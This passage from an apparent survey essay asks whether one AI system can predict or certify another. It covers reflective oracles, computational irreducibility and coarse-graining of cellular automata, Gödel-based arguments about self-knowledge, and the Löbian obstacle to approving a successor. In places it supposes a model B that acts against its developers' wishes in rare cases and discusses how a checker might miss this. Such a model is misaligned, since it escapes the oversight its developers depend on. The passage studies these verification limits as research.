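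*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) makes a broader claim, that a consistent reasoner cannot compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate in arbitrary deterministic environments where small errors grow. The paper gives only a sketch of a proof, which relies on the reasoner having to check an error bound for every length of time and every starting point. But a single rule can cover all those cases. For example, if any small error doubles at each step, a reasoner that starts with an error of one in a million and tolerates an error of one in ten can work out that its forecasts are good for 16 steps, since 2^16 millionths is about 0.066 and 2^17 millionths is about 0.13. The claim could therefore be true only of a method that has to work in every environment.

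### Machines that answer at random

A more basic difficulty than defiance arises when A and B are both reasoning about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate it with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will choose, both loop forever. If each could somehow foresee the other's choice, one of them would always do better by switching.

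Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary black box that programs can consult about programs, including ones that consult the same box. A program gives the oracle a program M and a number p, and asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if it is greater and "no" if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

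Now let M be a program that does the opposite of its forecast. It asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time. Then r would be 1 and M would never output 1, which is a contradiction.
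- If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time. Then r would be 0 and M would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and r = 1/2 is consistent.

So the oracle tosses a fair coin, and M outputs 1 half the time. If M asked about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would, by the same reasoning, answer "yes" with probability 0.7. Another program can still learn M's odds to any precision by asking the oracle. In the 1/2 case, it gets a certain "yes" when it asks whether the probability is greater than 0.49 and a certain "no" when it asks about 0.51. But it cannot learn which way the coin will fall on a particular run.

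Doing the opposite has no fixed point if the only answers are "yes" and "no", but it has one if probabilities between them are allowed, as in the bridge forecast. The general proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same idea. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a version that matches each candidate oracle with the oracles that would answer correctly about programs using that candidate. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some candidate is matched with itself.

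Fallenstein and colleagues also show that when programs use a reflective oracle to choose their best action against one another, they play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, both programs choose heads half the time. Each can predict the other's probabilities exactly, but can predict its actual choice no better than chance.

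No one can build a reflective oracle, because no program can compute all its answers. The nearest substitute is a program that keeps revising its guesses and eventually settles on suitable odds for any given question, though it can't tell when it has settled. The oracle shows that agents can reason about each other without contradiction, but it doesn't give A a method for doing so.

### Agents that include themselves in their model

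Recent work uses reflective oracles to describe ideal learners that are part of the world they are learning about. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent starts out uncertain about itself and learns by watching what it does. If the possibilities it considers include the true account of itself and its surroundings, its predictions converge on the true probabilities, even when the surroundings contain other agents that are learning about it.

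An agent that treats its own behaviour as evidence also learns something about agents like it. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two identical copies playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate. Similarly, if B were produced by training A further, A's past behaviour would be some evidence about B's, but poor evidence about anything the further training changed.

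Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks how well an ideal predictor of this type does when it can't understand everything it observes. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over a vast class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is itself a member of the class. For every finite sequence σ, ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(σ), where ξ is the predictor, ν is any hypothesis in the class and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. The predictor therefore gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it. Over any number of predictions, a hypothesis with a 1,000-bit description can outscore the predictor by at most 1,000 bits in total, which after a million predictions is an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

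Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits come from a source too complicated for any hypothesis in the class. No hypothesis in the class is then true of the whole sequence. Kusum constructs one that predicts a repeat on every second bit and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the remaining bits. Because the predictor belongs to the class, so does the new hypothesis, and the bound applies. The two make the same forecasts on the remaining bits, so the bounded difference between them falls entirely on the repeated bits, and the predictor must learn to expect the repetition. By contrast, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern, according to a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Kusum cites.

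The result is about an ideal predictor with an oracle that nobody has, and learning may take far longer than A can wait. But the result distinguishes predicting everything a system does from learning one regularity in what it does, and the argument from self-prediction tends to treat these as the same.

### What A can predict about B

A and B are distinguishable in Wolpert's sense if their developers can ask each of them any question, regardless of what they ask the other. In that case, A and B cannot both be infallible about each other's answers. B is better placed to make exact forecasts because it has ten times as many weights and could run A with relatively little computation. A's developers can reverse this advantage by giving A a copy of B and a large enough computer while denying B any access to A. If A also has the random numbers that B will use to choose its words, A can reproduce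 B's next answer exactly.

Probabilistic forecasts require much less than full prediction. A might forecast that B will refuse a certain request with probability 0.98. Anyone can test such forecasts by collecting the requests to which A assigned 0.98 and checking whether B refused about 98 per cent of them. Neither Breuer's theorem nor Wolpert's prevents A from doing well on this test for most of what B does. If B hears the forecasts and reacts to them, A can look for a fixed point, a probability that is still accurate after B hears it. One exists as long as B's chance of refusing changes continuously with the number A announces.

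But A could do well on this test without learning what it needs to know. Suppose B acts against its developers' wishes in one conversation in a million. If A always predicts good behaviour, it will be right 999,999 times in a million but learn nothing about the exception. To find the exception before B reaches it, A would need a way to work out what B would do in situations B has not yet met, preferably one faster than running B through all of them.

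## The view that complex behaviour has no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that no method can find the outcome of most complicated systems much faster than running them. He calls such systems computationally irreducible. A clock is reducible, because a single division is enough to work out where its hands will be in a thousand years. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he argues that an AI able to use the full power of computation would be irreducible, and that nobody could then guarantee that it will "never do anything bad".

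### Rule 30

Wolfram's best-known example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. In the elementary kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, elementary rules. This is the table for Rule 30:

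| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, which gives the rule its name. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the rule produces these rows:

```
row 0        1
row 1       111
row 2      11001
row 3     1101111
row 4    110010001
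row 5   11011110111
row 6  1100100001001
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and looks random from there on. Computing every row up to the millionth takes about a trillion cell updates, and nobody knows a much faster way to find the middle value of that row.

Some rules that look just as unpromising do have shortcuts. Rule 60 sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of the cell and its left neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1, it produces an intricate triangle, but anyone can write down row 1,048,576 (2^20) without computing the rows before it, because every row whose number is a power of two has a 1 at each end and 0s everywhere else.

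Even Rule 30 is partly predictable. Every row from row 2 onwards begins 110, including the millionth. The first cell of a new row comes from the pattern 001, which gives 1. The second comes from 010 or 011, which both give 1, and the third comes from 110 or 111, which both give 0. Wolfram calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

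### From simple rules to AI

Wolfram bases his view on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If that is true, brains, mathematics and computers have no advantage over the systems they are used to predict, and making the checker A more capable would not help. Developers could rule out surprises only by restricting an AI to reducible computations, which would take away much of its power.

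In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, published in July 2026, Wolfram illustrates the danger of unexpected behaviour with small Turing machines. One with four modes adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Another gives only even outputs until it receives 32, when it gives 9. He expects trained neural networks to behave unexpectedly too, and thinks we can be no more sure of them than of trained wild animals.

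He also asks why anyone would run a program if they could foresee everything it will do. But A needs to foresee only one property of B. We know a sorting program's output will be in order before we run it, but we run it because we don't know what that order is.

Wolfram himself proves a guarantee of this kind. He describes a cellular automaton that should turn any block of n cells into a block of 2n. The cells inside the block change in a complicated way, but the edge of the changing region either stays put or moves inwards, so the disorder cannot spread. The edge could stop for good only if the pattern inside died out, which the rule never allows. So the process always finishes with the right result, even though nobody has a formula for the steps in between.

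It is also uncertain how far the argument applies to language models. In 2023 Wolfram thought that ChatGPT's network did only "shallow" computation, because data passes through it only once. He suspected that feeding its own text back into it made any computation possible in principle, but that this mattered little in practice. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer feed back far more text, so there is less reason to assume that their computation is shallow.

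In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2025) argue that any AI capable of general intelligence will explore behaviour outside predictable limits, so no one can fully align it with human values. They base this on the work of Turing, Gödel and Chaitin, including Turing's discovery that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can. But a machine that can run every program need not run the harmful ones, just as most laptops never run a virus although they could run almost any of them. A program can also carry out any calculation and still print only even numbers, if its last step doubles the result.

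Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think full alignment is impossible, so they propose having AIs with different and partly overlapping goals compete with one another. This proposal also needs some predictability, because without any reliable knowledge of how advanced AIs behave, nobody could say that competition would keep them in check.

### What has been proved

The claim that most complicated systems are irreducible is a conjecture. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a 2006 paper by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, describes it as a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. The only elementary rule they knew had been proved irreducible was Rule 110, which can imitate any computer given the right starting row. Some questions about Rule 110 are therefore undecidable, such as whether a given row will ever settle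 down. As with the halting problem, undecidability does not show that any particular case lacks a shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld say they equate undecidability with irreducibility for lack of a better definition.

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which proved that some problems have no fast solution. One such problem concerns programs that answer "yes" or "no", each identified by a number. The problem is to find out what program d answers on input k within T steps, where T may grow with the length of the input. A program that hasn't answered by then counts as answering "no".

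No program can always determine within T steps whether a given program will halt within T steps. The proof adds a time limit to the diagonal argument used for the halting problem. If such a predictor existed, a program that did the opposite of what it predicted would take hardly any longer to run, and running that program on its own code would produce a contradiction. Unlike the halting problem, this problem is solvable, and about T² steps are enough.

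The theorem shows that no single method predicts every program faster than the programs themselves run, but it doesn't show that Rule 30 is one of the hard cases. To prove that, someone would have to rule out every faster method of finding the millionth middle cell, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Lloyd's deciders

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the theorem to decisions. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, defines a decider as anything that takes in information, processes it and produces a decision, such as a person, a dog or a phone's operating system. If a computer could simulate the deciders, the theorem applies to them, and any general method for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders take. This is also true when a decider tries to predict itself, so in general it cannot find out what it will decide faster than by deciding.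 Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if physical law determines everything they do.

The theorem is about the number of computational steps, not the time they take. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works and announces its decision first. The theorem also shows only that prediction *sometimes* requires this many steps. Lloyd claims at one point that anyone predicting our decisions must on average do at least as much computation as we do, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

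His own appendix contains a counterexample. For years, he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. Knowing his past orders was enough, so she presumably did not simulate his brain.

### Merging cells into blocks

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a process could be irreducible in its details and still predictable on a larger scale. They used coarse-graining, which meant merging every block of N neighbouring cells into one cell, thereby losing information, and looking for a simpler rule that the merged cells obey exactly. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then merging must give the same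 result as merging first and running the new rule for one step.

One of their examples is Rule 146, which produces rows that look random. It gives 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001, and 0 for the other five. If we divide the row into blocks of three and replace each block with 1 if it is 111 and with 0 otherwise, we can work out the rule for the merged cells by hand.

1. Suppose that three neighbouring cells are all 1 after a step. Their values came from five old cells, which contain three overlapping patterns of three. Each of these must have been 111, 100 or 001.
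2. The pattern after 100 has to begin with 00, so it must be 001. The one after that has to begin with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 gives a 1. The only way to get three 1s in a row is therefore from 111 three times over, which means that all five old cells were 1.
3. By the same reasoning, those five 1s came from seven, and the seven came from nine. In the other direction, nine 1s always shrink to seven, then five, then three.
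4. So a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side of it are all 111 now.

The merged cells therefore follow Rule 128, which gives 1 only for 111. Under Rule 128, every finite stretch of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step until it disappears. This lets us make exact forecasts about Rule 146 without computing the steps in between. If the longest run of 1s in the starting row has 1,001 cells, then three 1s in a row never appear from step 500 onwards.

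The merger leaves out a great deal. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of a starting row without changing the merged row. The difference spread through the detailed pattern in a complex way, with no limit in space or time, but the merged rows stayed identical.

They found a merger for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that a larger computer would find mergers for these too. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched all blocks of up to seven cells for mergers that turn one elementary rule into another. They found none for 20 rules, the same 16 and four more. Their search was narrower in one respect, since the 2004 and 2006 work also allowed merged cells with more than two values. Song and Grochow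 presume that the other four have mergers in larger blocks, but they still list as an open question whether the 16 can be merged at all.

The figure of 240 includes some mergers that are nearly worthless. In Rule 110, the block 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If we replace that block by 1 and all other blocks of five by 0, the merged row is all 0s after one step and stays that way. This is an exact and permanent prediction about a system that can imitate any computer, but we learn almost nothing from it. A better example is an automaton with 14 cell values that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate every other automaton. With one way of completing its rule table, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to four values that never change, and these values track three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

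### The right merger for the question

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried many ways of merging states and kept the ones that worked, without first choosing a question that each merger had to help answer. We can use a merger to answer a question only if all the states it combines have the same answer. The merger for Rule 146 lets us predict whether there will be three 1s in a row, but not whether a particular cell will be 1. To judge B, A has to start from a question about B's objective and find an abstraction that preserves the answer.

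Israeli and Goldenfeld also give evidence that almost every cellular automaton has some merger if the blocks are large enough. Part of this evidence comes from blocks that can never reappear, like 01010, so it doesn't guarantee that the merger will be useful. *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, by Weeks, Polack and Stepney, uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to work out how mergers relate to the structures that emerge in an automaton.

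Even when a useful merger exists, it may be hard to find. There are 14 ways to merge blocks of two cells into 0s and 1s without turning everything into the same value, 65,534 ways for blocks of four, and about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow could search the last group on a laptop because their program abandons a whole family of candidates as soon as one requirement fails. In one case, the program needed 241,000 comparisons in its usual search order, but only 60 when they happened to start from the pattern 1010101. A would need equally good guesses about where to look in a network with a trillion weights.

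## The view that Gödel's theorems bar minds from understanding themselves

Computational irreducibility would mean that predicting B takes a lot of computation, but A could still learn what B does on any one input by running B for long enough. Some writers think logic sets a limit on self-knowledge that no amount of time can remove. They appeal to two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. People have used these theorems to argue that minds are not machines, that an AI cannot recognise its own limits, and that no mind can understand itself.

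### The two theorems

Gödel's theorems are about formal theories. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, they apply to any theory that meets three conditions.

- F is consistent.
- A program can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom of F.
- F contains a certain amount of arithmetic. For the first theorem, seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication are enough. The usual proofs of the second theorem also need a limited form of induction, the principle that whatever holds for 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds for all numbers.

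The first incompleteness theorem is that F's language then contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that F cannot prove the sentence that expresses F's consistency.

Some useful theories do not meet the conditions. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication proves or disproves every sentence in its language, and Alfred Tarski showed that the same is true of a standard theory of Euclidean geometry.

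The proof of the first theorem uses the same trick as the quine.

1. Give every sentence and every proof a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" becomes a statement about numbers, and F can prove or disprove it for any particular x and y.
2. Construct a sentence G such that F proves "G is true if and only if F does not prove G". The construction takes a text with a gap in it and fills the gap with the code of that same text.
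3. Suppose that F proves G. Some number then codes the proof, and F can confirm this, so F proves "F proves G". By step 2, F also proves "F does not prove G". That is a contradiction, so if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. Suppose that F disproves G. F then proves that some number codes a proof of G. By step 3 no number does, and F can confirm this for 0, for 1, for 2 and for every other number in turn. F would not strictly contradict itself, but it would prove that a number exists while ruling out every candidate.

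Gödel had to assume that F does not behave as in step 4. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this assumption by using a slightly different sentence.

If F is consistent, G is true, because G holds exactly when F does not prove it. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which step 3 rules out. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

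### Lucas and Penrose

The best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about minds from Gödel's theorems is *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), by the British philosopher John Lucas. He argued that for any consistent machine able to do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true, "but which we can see to be true", and concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

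Most experts think the argument fails, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. We can see that G is true if F is consistent, but F can prove that too. To do better than F, we would have to know that F is consistent, and people have no general way of knowing this. For example, suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can prove that some number is a counterexample, so the new theory is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the theory is consistent. Anyone who could see that this theory's Gödel sentence is true would therefore have settled Goldbach's conjecture.

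Experts can also be wrong about their own theories. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

*Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) sets out Penrose's answer. Suppose that F proves exactly the mathematical statements that Penrose finds "unassailably true", and that he knows this. Penrose thinks it would be unreasonable to doubt the basis of his own unassailable beliefs, so he must accept that F proves only truths. He must then accept F's Gödel sentence. But F does not prove that sentence, so F does not prove everything he finds unassailably true.

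Several critics, including the logician Solomon Feferman, published detailed objections to Penrose. McCullough objects that Penrose has to be certain that his own reasoning never leads to a falsehood, and that this certainty causes trouble whether or not he is a machine. McCullough's example is the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If Penrose believes it, it is false. So if all his beliefs are true, he does not believe it, and it is true. Penrose can follow this reasoning, so if he is also certain that all his beliefs are true, he will come to believe the sentence and thereby make it false.

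That argument does not involve computers. McCullough also describes a theory whose axioms include every truth of arithmetic, a set no program can list, and argues that the theory cannot prove its own consistency either. Even if human reasoning went beyond what computers can do, it could still be subject to the same limit.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued, more modestly than Lucas, that he might well be a Turing machine but that, if so, he could not find out which one. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, explains how that could be. We trust Peano arithmetic because we can see that its axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. But a program with millions of instructions might prove exactly the theorems that human mathematicians could ever prove, without anyone being able to see this from the instructions. If somebody gave us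 the program and it proved every major theorem without a mistake, we would have good evidence that it was consistent. That evidence would not be a mathematical proof, so our belief would not show that we can prove something the program can't.

Gaifman concludes that if a program captures all our mathematical reasoning, we can never fully grasp how it works, however much time and memory we have. He means that we can't understand it well enough to see, on mathematical grounds, that it never contradicts itself. Even without establishing that one semantic property, we could still have a complete description of the program, simulate it and explain many of its parts.

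### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, published in 1995, he noted that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. If people could in principle prove all of these truths, the human mind would therefore surpass any machine. Otherwise, there would be some truths that people could never prove. Gödel held that at least one of these alternatives is correct and that both might be. He described the unprovable truths as answers to Diophantine problems, which ask whether an equation has whole-number solutions.

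Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he acknowledged that his theorems did not prove the mind's superiority.

Fano and Graziani (2011), in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge*, quote Gödel on what would follow if the mind were a machine. We could recognise its results as true one at a time, but we could know only from experience that all of them were. The mind would then be a machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning".

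Fano and Graziani support this with their own argument. Let S be the set of arithmetical sentences that mathematicians could prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes. Assume that some program lists S and that the mathematicians know which one.

1. Because they know the program, they can write a sentence G that is true if and only if G is not in S.
2. They accept that every sentence in S is true. So if G were in S, it would be true, and then it would not be in S. Therefore G is not in S.
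3. This is exactly what G claims, so the mathematicians have proved G.
4. S contains everything they can prove, so G is in S, which is a contradiction.

So either no program lists S, or the mathematicians cannot know which program does. S is an idealisation, because real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems. Fano and Graziani note that more than one program fits any finite list of theorems. They think the result matters little to psychology. On their account, we could one day build a machine that reproduces all intelligent human behaviour, and we would lack only absolute certainty that it does.

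### From "cannot prove" to "cannot understand"

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter extended Gödel's result from proof to understanding. He suggested that being able to represent your own structure well enough "guarantees that you can never represent yourself totally". He offered the idea as a metaphor and warned against expecting results from logic to hold unchanged in other fields.

The logician Torkel Franzén devoted a book to such uses of the theorems, *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). In *The Limits of Self-Knowledge*, the essayist t1no cites him when complaining that many people read a philosophical claim into a purely formal result. The essay uses the second incompleteness theorem only as an analogy, and concludes that a mind cannot fully certify its own standards of self-knowledge but can still know what it is thinking.

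Other writers treat the theorems as direct evidence about minds. Azarian's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* claims Gödel proved that there are truths neither symbolic logic nor computation can deduce. But the theorem shows only that a given formal system F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G. Another theory can prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who use Gödel's theorems to support mysticism or the existence of God may be making the same mistake.

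There are several gaps between "F cannot prove its own consistency" and "F cannot understand itself". A sentence that F cannot prove is not a hidden part of F, whose axioms and rules are all open to inspection. Many sentences that a theory cannot prove have nothing to do with how the theory works. For example, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every number sequence of a certain kind eventually reaches zero (Goodstein's theorem).

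F can also prove a lot about itself. For any text and any sentence, it can prove whether the text is a proof of the sentence. It can prove that if it proves both A and "if A, then B", it also proves B. For each finite set of its own axioms, Peano arithmetic can prove that the set is consistent. It has no single proof that all its axioms are consistent together, even though any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them.

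The result also depends on how we express consistency. Rosser's sentence uses an altered notion of proof, in which a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite has a smaller code number. If F is consistent, the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense and the ordinary one. Yet F can prove that it never proves a contradiction in Rosser's sense.

Another theory can prove what F can't. The set theory ZF, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof that needs only very weak arithmetic and one principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, a form of induction along an ordering longer than the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic proves some things that Gentzen's theory can't, so a theory can prove another's consistency without being stronger overall.

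A mathematician who trusts F can add the axiom "F is consistent", then another that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on without end. McCullough points out that the mathematician could automate these steps too. But if the program included every step he would ever take, even his trust in the program itself, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent.

Even if F proved its own consistency, that would be no reason to trust F, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, including the one that expresses its consistency.

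### A preprint about AI

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) treats every AI as a finite set of rules for rewriting symbols and makes the much stronger claim that no such system can discover by itself that it has built-in limits. On this view, a chatbot that mentions its limitations is repeating what people told it. Buono adds that if consciousness requires this kind of self-knowledge, no finite system is fully conscious.

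The argument depends on the idea that rules act on symbols and never on the rules themselves. One of Buono's examples has two rules for addition:

```
0 + x → x
s(x) + y → s(x + y)
```

Here s(x) means the number after x. A rule applies only to expressions that match the shape of the rule's left-hand side, so some expressions fit no rule. Buono argues that the system cannot establish that such expressions exist. To do so, it would have to list its own rules, note the outermost symbol on the left of each, and identify which symbols never appear there.

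But that is easy to compute. Both left-hand sides have + as their outermost symbol, so neither rule applies to the expression 0. A program of a few lines could work this out, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can do the same with its own text. Any theory with enough arithmetic to meet Gödel's conditions can represent its rules as numbers, as in step 1 of Gödel's proof, and prove the supposedly unreachable fact that some expression fits none of them.

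Buono also argues more generally that a finite system has no room for the endless levels that representing itself would create. This is the regress that Yampolskiy described, and the quine shows that it can end after one step. If Buono were right, Gödel's proof would be impossible, because it relies on a theory that can represent its own proofs with as few as seven axioms. Buono's own argument uses Gödel's coding.

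Buono also wrongly claims that a program can decide whether a system can derive a given sentence, because it can list all the derivations. If the sentence is derivable, it will eventually appear on the list, but otherwise the search never ends. For any consistent theory that contains the seven axioms, no program can decide this for every sentence. Buono argues that no finite system can refute the theorem, because the theorem would apply to that system too, but this assumes that the theorem is true.

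Gödel's own theorem applies to the systems Buono has in mind, as long as they meet its conditions, but it supports a different conclusion. A program can construct F's Gödel sentence from F's axioms, and F can prove that, if F is consistent, it will never prove this sentence. A machine that reasons by F's rules can therefore discover one of its own limits without help, though it cannot prove that limit without assuming that it is consistent.

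### Certifying one's own reasoning

McCullough uses a thought experiment to show why more intelligence would not remove the "if". Suppose scientists can read a woman's beliefs directly from her brain. When they ask her a question, a light labelled "yes" or "no" flashes to show which answer she believes. They ask her, "Will the 'no' light flash?" She is wrong whichever answer she believes, like Wolpert's devices when the question is about their own conclusion. She can avoid a mistake only by forming no belief.

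Now suppose she is certain she never makes mistakes. She can work out that she will not form a belief, so neither light will flash, and the answer must be "no". She now believes this, and the "no" light flashes. Her certainty that she is always right has led her into error, and thinking harder would not have helped.

McCullough infers that the better we understand our own reasoning, the less certain we can be that it is sound. This applies to the kind of certainty a proof gives. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic because its axioms seem plainly true and long use has turned up no contradiction, not because it proves its own consistency. Gaifman points out that a computer could also form beliefs from a continuous stream of evidence, and he thinks it is unclear how far the argument against machines extends to that case.

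The theorems therefore restrict A much less than people often suppose. They apply directly to A only if its conclusions form a consistent theory, and a language model that sometimes contradicts itself does not meet that condition. A also has to find out whether B steers towards what its developers asked for. This is a different question from whether a theory is consistent, and the theorems give no reason to think that A cannot answer it. They do matter if B reasons by the same rules as A, and A has to decide whether to trust everything B proves. To do so, A would have to trust its own rules in general, and Löb's theorem, a 1955 generalisation of Gödel's second, shows that A cannot justify this by a proof that uses those rules.

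## The view that an agent cannot prove its successor trustworthy

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory and acts only on what it can prove. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that such an agent cannot approve a successor that works the same way, even an exact copy of itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

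### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that meets Gödel's conditions, and let □φ be the arithmetic sentence expressing "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ", only if T proves φ. Most mathematicians would accept, for example, that if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture.

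The proof needs three facts. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves that sentence. T can also prove this first fact about itself. Finally, T proves that if it proves both φ and φ → ψ, it proves ψ.

1. As with Gödel's sentence G, we can construct a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
2. If T proves L, then it proves □L → φ, by step 1. It also proves □L, by the first fact, and so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
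3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this means that T proves □L → φ.
4. By step 1, □L → φ is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves □L.
5. From □L and step 3, T proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

### Why A cannot approve its own copy

Suppose A acts only after proving in the theory T that the action is safe, where "safe" might mean that it won't cause any user's password to leak. B follows the same rule and also uses T. To switch B on, A must first prove that doing so is safe, and the natural proof has four steps.

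1. A reads B's code and proves that B does x only after finding a proof in T that x is safe.
2. So if B does x, T proves that x is safe.
3. If T proves that x is safe, x is safe.
4. So everything B does is safe, and A may switch B on.

Step 3 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "x is safe", and A needs it for every action x that B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular x only if T already proves that x is safe. If the developers made step 3 an axiom of T for every x, T would prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones such as publishing all the passwords.

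The obstacle is the same whether B is larger than A, smaller than A, or A itself the next day. A might be able to approve a much larger B if B used a weaker theory than A's. For example, if A reasons in the set theory ZF, it can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true.

A could avoid step 3 by checking each of B's proofs before B acts, but it would then have to supervise everything B does. A also can't expect to work out B's actions in advance. MIRI's *New report*, which introduces a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that if an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and they call an agent's attempts to reason reliably about successors it can't predict "Vingean reflection".

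The obstacle does not show that B is dangerous. Developers who believe that T proves only truths can accept step 3, because they don't have to justify it within T. They can then conclude that B is as safe as A. But A's rule makes it reject B, a copy that is exactly as reliable as A.

### Theories that support other theories

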